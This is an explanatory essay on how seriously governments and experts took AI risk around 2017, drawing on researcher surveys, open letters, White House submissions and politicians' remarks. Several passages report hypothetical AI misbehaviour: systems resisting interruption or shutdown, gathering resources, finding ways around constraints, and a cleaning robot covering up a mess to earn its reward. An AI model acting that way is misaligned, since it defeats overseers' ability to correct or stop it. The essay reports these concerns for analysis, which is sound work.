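# How seriously governments took the risks of artificial intelligence around 2017

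## What it means for a government to take AI risk seriously

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or planning a route. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, often with military funding, but the United States had no policy guidance specifically on AI until October 2016. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. In the same years, some researchers and well-known business figures publicly warned that the technology could do serious harm.

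It is hard to determine whether political leaders took those warnings seriously, partly because "seriously" can mean anything from mentioning the risks in a speech to passing a new law, and "AI risk" can mean anything from lost jobs to human extinction.

### What AI could do by 2017

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, acknowledged in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that practitioners had no agreed definition of AI. But it distinguished narrow AI from general AI, a distinction most people in the field would accept. Narrow AI performs one kind of task, such as playing a game or recognising images. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, would match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would go further and be far more capable than people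 at nearly all of these tasks. Some people expect that a sufficiently intelligent AI could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on until machines greatly surpassed people. The Council thought it far from certain that this was possible.

Every AI system in use in 2017 was narrow, and most of the recent progress had come from machine learning. To catch fraudulent log-ins, for example, a company's engineers collect past log-in attempts and label each one as fraudulent or honest. They then choose a model, which is a mathematical rule with adjustable numbers (sometimes hundreds of millions of them), and a training procedure changes those numbers until the rule's answers fit the labels well. Finally, the engineers test the rule on examples they held back from training. Because nobody writes the rule by hand, it is hard to explain why it works, and it can fail in ways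 no person would. Researchers could make pictures that looked like random noise to people but that an image-recognition model labeled, with high confidence, as a particular object.

Even so, the gains were large. On a popular image-recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people.

The demonstration that reached presidents and prime ministers, though, came from Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many for a computer to work through, and for decades the best programs played like human amateurs. DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, overcame this with a program named AlphaGo. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, one neural network (a layered model loosely inspired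 by the brain) picked out plausible moves and another predicted the winner, so the program could search only the promising lines of play. It trained first on games between human experts and then by playing against versions of itself.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his time, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017), a Reuters story published by Fortune, reports that Chinese officials attended the opening game and that many people had thought such a win was decades off.

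Officials should have taken the Go matches as strong evidence that progress on a well-defined task could outrun forecasts, but as weak evidence about how near general AI was. AlphaGo could only play Go, and the Council, writing seven months after the Seoul match, called it "tempting but incorrect" to infer broad abilities from success at one task. Yoav Shoham, the Stanford computer scientist who conceived the AI Index, a yearly set of statistics on the field, made the same point when the first edition came out in 2017. In Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, he credited AI with "truly amazing strides" but said computers still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old.

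### The harms under discussion

AI risk here means any serious harm from AI. People in 2017 worried about quite different harms, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

The risk to jobs came up most readily. *Artificial Intelligence*, a primer for policymakers from the Wilson Center in Washington (Bowser, Sloan and colleagues, 2017), gave two very different estimates, and a minister could find expert support for either. One was that 47 per cent of jobs could be automated in the next few decades. The other was 6 per cent, because most occupations mix tasks that a machine could do with tasks that it could not.

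Bias and privacy were already practical problems. Researchers had found software that showed advertisements for well-paid jobs to men more often than to women. Other programs could combine details such as a birth date and employment history to infer that somebody had a chronic illness, and an insurer might then use that to refuse cover. The victim would struggle to prove what had happened, since companies often protect their methods as trade secrets. Accidents were a concern wherever software controlled physical equipment, because a system that works well in the laboratory may meet a situation on the road that its designers did not anticipate.

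Misuse means that the system works as intended but its user intends harm. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, listed mass surveillance, intimate profiling and tailored persuasion among the possible misuses. Autonomous weapons overlap with this category, but diplomats discussed them separately. Military drones in 2017 could follow a programmed route but did not choose their own targets. Critics feared weapons that would, because it was unclear how the Geneva Conventions would apply to them and no treaty prevented an arms race.

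Rivalry between states is a different sort of risk because it makes the others worse. In January 2017, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, spoke of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. He expected the problem to be especially hard where national governments were involved. The last risk is loss of control, in which a very capable system would act against human wishes and people could not correct or stop it. Policymakers tended to hear the names of Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in connection with this risk.

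A leader could take one AI risk seriously and dismiss another without being inconsistent. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) breaks the common distinction between "near-term" and "long-term" AI risks into four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Biased hiring software uses existing AI, and its effects are immediate, well documented and limited in scale. Loss of control over AI is the opposite on all four counts. Autonomous weapons fall in between, since they need only modest advances on existing technology but could have extreme results. A politician who cares most about certainty will therefore rank these risks differently from one who cares most about severity.

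Another, more mundane reason is probably that governments already had labour ministries, transport regulators and defence departments, and the Council advised starting with existing rules wherever a risk fell within them. The Department of Transportation was the obvious body to handle self-driving cars, but there was no obvious body to handle loss of control. The Council discussed jobs, fairness, cybersecurity and weapons in some detail, but decided that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

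An improbable risk may still deserve attention if that attention might reduce the danger. Dafoe complained of a common misunderstanding that anyone who pays attention to a technological risk must think it likely, or must think the technology bad on balance.

### The policy agenda and four levels of seriousness

Governments cannot attend to everything. Political scientists use the term policy agenda for the limited set of problems and solutions that officials are seriously working on at a given time. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes John Kingdon's definition of the agenda as the list of subjects getting "some serious attention" from government officials. A problem can be obvious for years without reaching the agenda. *Agenda-Setting*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of obesity, which the European Union took up in 2005 although the problem had been apparent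 long before. Reaching the agenda does not guarantee action either. Signé (2026) points out in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that governments never adopt some of the policies that reach it.

There is a large body of theory on how problems get onto government agendas. Distinguishing four levels helps in judging how seriously a government took AI risk.

| Level | What officials do | Observable sign |
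|---|---|---|
| Mentioning | They raise AI, or a risk from it, in public | The words appear in a speech, debate or document |
| Understanding | They grasp what AI can and cannot do, and how a harm would come about | They describe real systems correctly, keep narrow and general AI apart, and give a mechanism for the harm |
| Ranking | They weigh the risk against other problems | The risk has a place in an ordered list, or some other priority gives way to it |
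| Committing | They spend something scarce on reducing the risk | Money, staff, a new office, a treaty position or a law |

Understanding is the hardest of these to observe. Bowser and colleagues thought it "extremely difficult" for policymakers, as outsiders, to judge where AI was heading, because they knew so little about how it worked. An official document that gets the technology right is good evidence that whoever drafted it understood the technology. The Council's passage on noise images shows that somebody in the White House, though not necessarily the president, understood how machine learning fails.

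A government can be committed to AI even when its country's press barely covers the subject. When AlphaGo played Ke Jie, Chinese censors blocked the online broadcast, and McDonald (2017), in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*, found only brief newspaper reports and no television coverage. The sparse coverage did not mean the government was indifferent, since the State Council issued its plan for AI less than two months after the last game, on 20 July according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). A government can also commit before it has had much time to understand AI. South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, called a hasty meeting two days after Lee Sedol's final game, and on the same day the government promised 1 trillion won (about $840 million) by 2020, according to HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*.

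### Three ways to misread the record

The South Korean money was a real commitment, but it was for building up an AI industry. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalls that Korean newspapers had carried alarming headlines, including "The 'Horrifying Evolution' of Artificial Intelligence", while Park described AlphaGo as a wake-up call about the importance of emerging technologies.

The easiest mistake to make with documents from these years is probably to read enthusiasm for AI as concern about its risks. Two professors who advised Beijing said that the Go matches had spurred Chinese politicians to invest, according to The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017), citing the New York Times. In its plan, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition", in the translation that *Computational Power and the Social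 Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes, and set the goal of world leadership by 2030. A commentator for the Council on Foreign Relations compared the Lee match to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that pushed the United States into the space race. The comparison is apt, but the fear Sputnik produced was of falling behind, which gives a government a reason to go faster.

Another mistake is to collect striking quotations. The National Science and Technology Council's report uses the phrase "extinct at worst" about humanity, but it is describing other people's fears. The Council's own view, given a few lines later, is that such concerns should hardly affect policy. The Executive Office of the President's follow-up report on automation called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers who lose out and to spread the benefits. Quoted alone, the phrase sounds like alarm about AI in general.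 Even an accurate quotation reveals little about how often an official said such things or what else was on that official's mind.

A fair judgment of governments in 2017 also has to allow for hindsight. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, quotes Lee Sedol, who now sees in AlphaGo "a definitive preview of the AI era", and points to a later system that predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins and a model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Officials in 2017 had none of this later evidence, but they did have a long record of failed promises about AI. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. As late as November 2017, Bowser and colleagues wrote that the new interest in AI did not seem to coincide with fundamental advances. That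 view now looks wrong, but it was not foolish at the time.

Still, officials' limited knowledge in 2017 does not excuse everything. Dafoe warned against being overconfident that something will happen, being equally overconfident that it won't, and using uncertainty as a reason not to investigate. Officials could have avoided all three mistakes without knowing what would happen by 2026, so it is fair to judge them on whether they did.

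### The four levels applied to a speech

Imagine a minister of industry, in an invented country, speaking in the autumn of 2017:

"Last year a computer beat one of the greatest Go players alive. Machines that can think like that will soon be treating our patients. Some people say they will turn on us one day, but I consider that science fiction. I worry about lorry drivers losing their jobs. So we are putting 300 million into a national AI institute, to make sure our companies lead the world, and 6 million into retraining drivers, starting in January."

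Each risk should be assessed separately. On jobs, the minister mentions the risk and shows some understanding of it, since driving is a narrow task and companies were already testing self-driving vehicles. But the step from Go to medicine is exactly the extrapolation that the National Science and Technology Council warned against, and it would not count as foresight even if AI did later treat patients. There is little evidence of how the risk to jobs ranks against other priorities. The retraining money is one-fiftieth of the institute's, which suggests that industrial growth comes first, but nothing indicates whether drivers' jobs outrank, say, housing or flood defence. The 6 million counts as a commitment if it appears in the budget.

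The minister briefly mentions loss of control and dismisses it. There may be good reasons for dismissing it, but the minister gives none, so the speech doesn't show whether the minister understood the risk. The speech leaves out bias, misuse and weapons, but that means little in a single speech by an industry minister, because the justice or defence ministry may have been working on them. The 300 million is the largest commitment in the speech, but none of it counts towards AI risk unless the institute's founding documents set some aside for safety research. Those documents would be worth finding, along with the January budget and any briefing the minister's staff wrote beforehand.

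## What AI experts were warning about, and how far they agreed

A minister who dismissed loss of control as science fiction in 2017 might have been ignoring the experts or repeating what some of them said. To tell which, one needs to know how concerned people with relevant knowledge were about AI risk. The evidence comes from surveys, in which researchers answered set questions confidentially, and from public statements, which people signed to get others to listen.

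### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the most careful survey of the period in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (May 2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied in May and June 2016, shortly after the Seoul match.

The survey's main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher bar than general AI. Each respondent gave three dates, each paired with a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The result was a 10 per cent chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years (by 2061). Respondents disagreed a great deal. Researchers who had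 taken their first degree in Asia gave even odds within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave even odds within 74 years.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers, sometimes greatly. Some respondents were asked when machines could take over every occupation, rather than every task. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the average forecast was 122 years for occupations and 45 for tasks. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account from the group that ran the survey, shows an even larger gap. Among respondents asked for the chance of each event within 20 years, the median was 10 per cent for tasks and 0.01 per cent for occupations.

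Even asking for a probability instead of a date changed the answers. People asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent typically answered 40 years ahead, while those asked for the chance 40 years ahead typically answered 30 per cent. Grace and colleagues knew of no good reason to prefer either form, so they averaged the two. A politician could have found figures in the same paper to support the view that general AI was close or that it was generations away.

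Some of the forecasts have since proved much too late. Respondents expected a machine to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for school pupils, in 2025. The dates were therefore weak evidence, and an official would have been wise to treat 2061 as the middle of a very wide range.

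Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20 per cent for "extremely good", 25 for good, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad and 5 for "extremely bad", such as human extinction. (Medians need not add up to 100.) The 5 per cent is therefore conditional on the machines existing, and it covers disaster by any route, including misuse, war and loss of control. Multiplying it by the even chance of arrival by 2061 gives a chance of roughly 2.5 per cent that the machines arrive by then and the long-run outcome is extremely bad. This is a crude estimate, since it mixes an average with a median and assumes that an early arrival is no more dangerous than a late one. Risk officials make similar estimates for floods and pandemics, and 2.5 per cent would be alarming for either.

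AI Impacts itself raised the possibility that respondents who gave figures like 5 per cent were misusing small probabilities. When another team put similar questions to researchers in 2019, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The exact figure probably deserves little weight, but the typical researcher gave a probability above zero, which is harder to explain away.

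Survey respondents also assessed an argument about loss of control by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argued that a system that is very good at making decisions will pursue the objective its designers gave it. If they left out something people care about, the system may push that to an extreme. It will also tend to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help with almost any task. Seventy per cent of respondents thought this pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, and only about 8 per cent thought it more valuable.

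Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research in general more priority, and about 12 per cent wanted it to have less. The definition of safety research was broad, including work on making models easier to interpret and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. Someone could therefore want more of it without worrying about human extinction.

### Three public statements

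The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter on AI in January 2015. It had more than 150 original signatories, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the founders of DeepMind, Russell, and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. The signatories wanted more research on making AI beneficial and keeping it under human control, but made no specific demand of governments. An accompanying twelve-page document listed topics from self-driving cars and job losses to the possibility of a dangerous superintelligence.

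A signature on this letter is only weak evidence of alarm. Max Tegmark, the physicist who circulated it, was looking for common ground in a call for research that people could sign whether they saw superintelligence as a threat to humanity's existence or, like Oren Etzioni, thought one-sided press coverage was unfair to the field.

In January 2017 the same institute gathered researchers, executives and scholars at Asilomar, in California, where they drew up 23 principles. The organisers kept only those that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Hassabis, Russell, Musk and Hawking signed, along with more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers. The signatories agreed that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there was no consensus. They also agreed that people should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact,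 meaning their probability multiplied by the harm they would do. It was significant that so many researchers endorsed this rule, because it covers unlikely risks too. The principles contained little concrete advice for governments. The signatories called on states to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and on policymakers and researchers to talk to each other.

The letter of August 2017 focused more narrowly on autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, organised it, and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed it, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. They addressed the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Those states had set up a group of experts to discuss autonomous weapons, but the United Nations had just cancelled the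 group's first meeting because some governments had not paid their dues. The founders warned of a third revolution in warfare and asked the states to prevent an arms race and protect civilians. News reports often described this as a call for a ban, although the founders left the states to decide how to meet these requests.

The experts' clearest demand on governments concerned autonomous weapons. On superintelligence, the most extreme risk, they asked mainly for research, and the statements available to governments in 2017 contained plenty of research agendas but nothing resembling a draft law.

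### What experts told the White House

The disagreements are easier to see in what people wrote individually. In 2016, before the National Science and Technology Council finished its report, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited the public to comment on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to control very advanced AI, collected passages from fourteen of the replies in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI picked passages about safety and the long term, so they overrepresent people with something to say about superintelligence, but they do show the range of opinion.

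Nick Bostrom replied for the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford, and proposed four topics that he considered ready for funding:

- how to supervise a system when feedback on its behaviour is sparse
- how to build a system that has no incentive to resist interruption
- how to stop a system from taking its objective so literally that it causes damage
- how to infer what people want when they are not perfectly rational

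MIRI's Nate Soares also wanted research on control. He wrote that the real danger was systems that "pursue their programmed goals all too well", and that the worry had little to do with machines becoming conscious and rebelling, as in films. Although MIRI was one of the most worried organisations in the field, he recommended against broad regulation, because experts were so uncertain and AI could do so much good. Officials who declined to regulate advanced AI in 2016 were following this advice.

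The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, also called safety research urgent and wanted a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It pointed out that software could make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people could monitor, as in high-speed financial trading, and suggested that government consider limits in some settings. But it wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom had described them, and that research should not suffer because of "false perceptions of threat".

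The difference in tone reflected a technical disagreement. The AAAI considered loss of control of an AI system "no different" from loss of control of any other autonomous machine, which implies that engineers could adapt methods they already used elsewhere. Andrew Critch, also of MIRI, thought that a sufficiently capable system might find clever ways around its constraints, so its designers would have to search for weaknesses as a security team does, and would need a theory of how it would behave before they switched it on. On the AAAI's view, ordinary safety regulators could deal with the problem as it developed, while Critch's view implied that waiting to see what went wrong could be fatal.

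The survey answers, from about the same time, only partly support the AAAI's account of its members' opinions. Researchers doubted that superintelligence would arrive suddenly much more than they doubted that it would arrive at all. Half of the respondents thought it unlikely that AI doing its own research would set off explosive technological progress within five years. The median estimate of the chance of vastly superhuman machines was 10 per cent within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 50 per cent within thirty years of it.

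Business and free-market groups were more dismissive. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. That was a poor reply to the worried researchers, since Soares had expressly denied it. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, had a better argument. He wrote that nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI, so officials should not speak as though it were known. He weakened this argument somewhat by dismissing such scenarios as material for "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

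Not all the technology companies agreed with the Chamber. Google recommended *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that some of its researchers had co-written about practical failures, such as a cleaning robot that covers up a mess to earn its reward. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, suggested public funding for early work on systems that share their users' values. Boeing's Manuel Beltran wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", which was gloomier than almost anything the academics wrote.

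### Who counts as an expert

Whether a government looks complacent depends heavily on whose opinion it is measured against. The AAAI complained that prominent people from outside the field were stoking fears of superintelligence, and the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI complained of "celebrity non-experts". That was fair comment on Hawking, whose physics gave him no special insight into how soon general AI might arrive, but it was less fair as a reason to ignore the warnings, because Russell and the founders of DeepMind had signed the same letter as Hawking. An official who knew of the warnings only through Musk, who urged US governors in July 2017 to regulate AI early, would have missed that AI experts supported them too.

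Forecasts differed far less between technical specialisms than between researchers who had studied in Asia and in North America, where the gap was 44 years. Walsh (2017) put a similar question to a wider group in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. The median date for an even chance was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, against 2057 for the nearest equivalent question in the survey by Grace and colleagues. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier survey cited in the White House report, found a median of 2040 among people at conferences on general AI and 2050 among highly cited AI researchers.

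This choice probably has more effect on which risks respondents rank first. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected to a later survey in the series because it left out conferences on fairness and ethics, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. People who study biased software might well rank that harm higher. Mitchell also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. The 2016 data offer some support, since respondents averaged about nine years in the field and non-respondents about eleven. Seniority did not predict the dates respondents forecast, but that check did not cover their views on risk.

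Self-selection can distort results far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50 per cent, while the researchers' median on a similar question was 5 per cent.

Executives know what their companies are building, but they have money at stake, which can tempt them to exaggerate the technology's power or play down its dangers. Policy scholars such as Dafoe know about arms races and treaties, on which machine-learning researchers have no particular authority. On the risk of losing control of AI, the surveyed researchers are probably the best available baseline for 2017, because they were numerous, technically informed and not chosen for their opinions. Nearly any government of the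 time will look negligent if judged by Musk's warnings, but one that paid for safety research and ignored superintelligence will look sensible if judged by the AAAI's views.

### What later surveys found

Several surveys have followed the 2016 one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest in the series, from late 2023.

| Survey | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
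|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 (different team, slightly different definition) | 296 | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

The expected date hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, but by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was thirteen years earlier. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016. Researchers were therefore concerned about extreme outcomes before ChatGPT, and officials in 2017 could have read about it. The share of researchers who wanted safety research to have more priority rose from 48 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023.

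The wording of survey questions still led to inconsistent answers. In 2023 the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent. A different group of respondents, asked about the chance of the same result through human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, although this is only one of the ways it could happen and so cannot be more probable than the result as a whole.

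Work from 2024 onwards seems at first to conflict. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that this was before models that reason step by step arrived. The survey asked respondents to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and 3 per cent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the survey suggests they are not.

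That conclusion goes too far, because a researcher can put a 5 per cent chance on extinction and still worry most about disinformation, which 86 per cent of respondents in 2023 thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents gave a probability in one survey and a top priority in the other. The later survey's response rate was also only 4 per cent, against 15 per cent in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the organisers of the older series defend their own methods.

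Experts are not always more worried than the public. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 120 authors from leading machine-learning conferences with those of 400 registered US voters. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. More than half of each group wanted treaties and other international bodies to manage the risks. However, the expert sample was small and came from 8,000 invitations.

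The most recent warnings are more urgent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business went on as usual. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cost that much, so these figures are not comparable with the 5 per cent for outcomes like extinction. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

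Opinion on the pace of development may have shifted further. In 2023, about 35 per cent of researchers thought slower progress would be best for humanity, and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. None of the three statements of 2015 to 2017 had called for either.

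## What political leaders said about AI

A politician's remark about AI is hard to interpret without knowing the occasion, what came just before and after it, and which risk the speaker meant. It also helps to know who had briefed the speaker and whether the speaker had any power to act on it. Hillary Clinton, for instance, sounded far more alarmed than Barack Obama or Theresa May, but she held no office at the time.

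### Obama and the power cord

Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of the technology magazine Wired and chose Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab, to discuss AI with him. They talked for over an hour that August in the Roosevelt Room of the White House, along with the magazine's editor, Scott Dadich. Wired put the interview online on 12 October, according to MIT News. In Slice of MIT's *Media Lab Director Joi Ito on Obama and AI*, Ito said that as far as he knew, this might have been the first time the president had discussed AI in depth in public.

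Dadich asked Obama about people like Musk and Bostrom, who feared that AI would outpace our ability to understand it. Obama's answer, which Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, began with what he considered the more immediate concern, "specialized AI", by which he meant narrow AI. He reasoned that if a computer could play Go, an algorithm that maximised profits on the New York Stock Exchange was probably within sight, and whoever had it first could bring down the market. Somebody else might use an algorithm to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles. He therefore told his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile actors breaking into computer systems, which he saw as an extension of existing cybersecurity work, but with better-equipped attackers.

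The words "as much" and "yet" keep Obama's remark from being a dismissal, though it is easy to quote as one. He ranked two risks and said which officials should worry about the first, which is more than most leaders did. But he introduced the directive with "I think", which sounds more like summing up his attitude in conversation than recalling a written order.

He also understood the subject fairly well. He distinguished narrow from general AI and explained how each harm could come about. He moved a little quickly from Go to share trading, although trading is at least another narrow task with a clear score. His missile example falls somewhere between misuse and loss of control, since a person gives the order but much of the danger comes from very effective software with only one job. That is fairly close to Soares's worry about systems that pursue their goals too well.

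Obama was more relaxed about general AI. Crosbie, who covered the interview for the website Inverse, quotes him as saying that we were a "reasonably long way away" from machines that decide people don't matter. Ito mostly agreed. He said a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but he thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama laughed and replied that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord" to pull it out in time.

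The president was joking, but he left out the hardest part of the problem, which is that a capable system might resist being switched off, as Russell and Bostrom had warned. Ito did not pursue the point and went on to talk about finding people who wanted to use AI for good.

Obama's choice of Ito as his guest probably shaped the conversation. He and several White House technology officials had met Ito over a long lunch in October 2015, and Obama referred to it several times in the interview. Ito said afterwards that he agreed with everything Obama had said. Musk's and Bostrom's fears came up second-hand, in a journalist's question.

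Dadich also asked whether AI might create a new kind of arms race. Obama said that international norms and ways of verifying them were in their infancy, for cybersecurity generally and for AI in particular. He wanted the United States, as the leading power in that field, to offer restraint if other countries did the same, but he doubted that Russia, China and Iran shared its values. His description of the problem was sensible, but he had little time left to work on it, with about five months left in office when he spoke and three when Wired published the interview. The White House report on AI published that month took a similar line to Obama's on superintelligence.

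### Mnuchin's radar screen

At an event held by the news site Axios on 24 March 2017, the interviewer Mike Allen asked Steven Mnuchin, Donald Trump's first Treasury secretary, about AI's effect on the workforce. Mnuchin answered that AI taking over American jobs was so far off that it was "not even on my radar screen". When Allen suggested it was seven years away, Mnuchin said he thought it was 50 to 100 (transcribed in Gizmodo, 2017).

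The organiser's report, Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017), has "our radar screen" instead of "my", and other outlets repeated that wording. The difference is small, but it matters because "my" describes what one man thinks about, while "our" sounds like the position of the Treasury or the whole administration. A critic who wants to use the remark as evidence about the US government should check the recording first.

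The replies were harsh. Cuban tweeted "Wow". DJ Patil, who had been the government's chief data scientist under Obama, suggested that Mnuchin look at the previous administration's report on AI. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (2017) called the prediction "dangerously ignorant". Lawrence Summers (2017), who had held Mnuchin's job under Bill Clinton, gave the most substantial response. He compared the remark to climate change denial and creationism. He argued that self-driving vehicles alone would affect millions of jobs within fifteen years, even on conservative projections, and that almost every economist who had studied the question thought technology had affected wages and employment more than trade had. Summers did not claim to know whether technology would destroy more jobs than it created, but he thought nobody could reasonably place all of its effects half a century away.

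The business journalist Alan Murray (2017) defended Mnuchin in *Give Mnuchin a Break*. After watching the full video, he concluded that Mnuchin had been talking about general, human-like AI, which many experts also thought was at least 50 years away. He also noted that Mnuchin had twice mentioned the need to invest in education and training. International Business Times UK's *Trump's treasury secretary on threat of robots taking jobs* provides good support for Murray's reading of what Mnuchin meant by AI. It quotes Mnuchin on self-driving cars: "That to me isn't artificial intelligence, that's computers".

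That definition makes Mnuchin's forecast defensible and quite ordinary, since it fell between the average forecasts for tasks and for occupations that Grace and colleagues published two months later. But Allen had asked about the workforce, and software can replace a driver without matching a person at everything, so Mnuchin never really answered the question.

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Problems*, thought that Summers and Mnuchin differed mostly in emphasis. In the version published by the World Economic Forum, *The robots shouldn't be stopped, but we need to keep things fair* (2017), he argued that governments should keep unemployment low, redistribute wealth and train workers, and that sounding the alarm about AI does nothing to bring those policies about. He concluded that the robots should not be on a Treasury secretary's radar at all.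 He has a point about remedies, since workers need much the same help whether they lose their jobs to software or to imports. But a finance ministry also has to judge how many workers will lose their jobs to software and how soon, so it has to follow the technology.

Mnuchin later corrected himself, telling the House Ways and Means Committee that he was "fully aware" that technology was changing and that workers needed to prepare, Axios reported. He explained that in March he had meant something like R2-D2, the robot in Star Wars. He now accepted the risk to jobs, but he announced nothing to reduce it.

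Murray criticised President Trump for talking so much about trade as a disruptive force and so little about technology. That is a fair criticism of what Trump emphasised about jobs, but it doesn't show how he saw the other risks of AI.

### Clinton after the campaign

Few politicians of the period wrote about extreme AI risk as openly as Hillary Clinton did in *What Happened* (2017), her memoir of the 2016 election. She wrote that Musk, Bill Gates, Hawking and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned that AI could one day pose an existential threat, and that she came home from every campaign visit to Silicon Valley more alarmed. Her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa, and she wrote that maybe she should have.

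Her own argument was thin. She asked whether readers had ever seen a film in which machines start thinking for themselves and it ends well, which is the scenario Soares had told the White House to set aside. She named well-known businessmen and a physicist but cited no AI researcher. She believed the warning, but nothing in the passage suggests she knew how the harm might come about.

The detail about her staff is more useful because, if it is even roughly true, a candidate who was worried about AI kept quiet for electoral reasons. Silence on the campaign trail is therefore poor evidence that a politician did not care. Clinton does not explain what her staff were afraid of, but presumably they thought voters in Iowa would find the subject strange, or that opponents would mock it. The story is partly a joke, and she told it after she had lost, when it carried no political risk.

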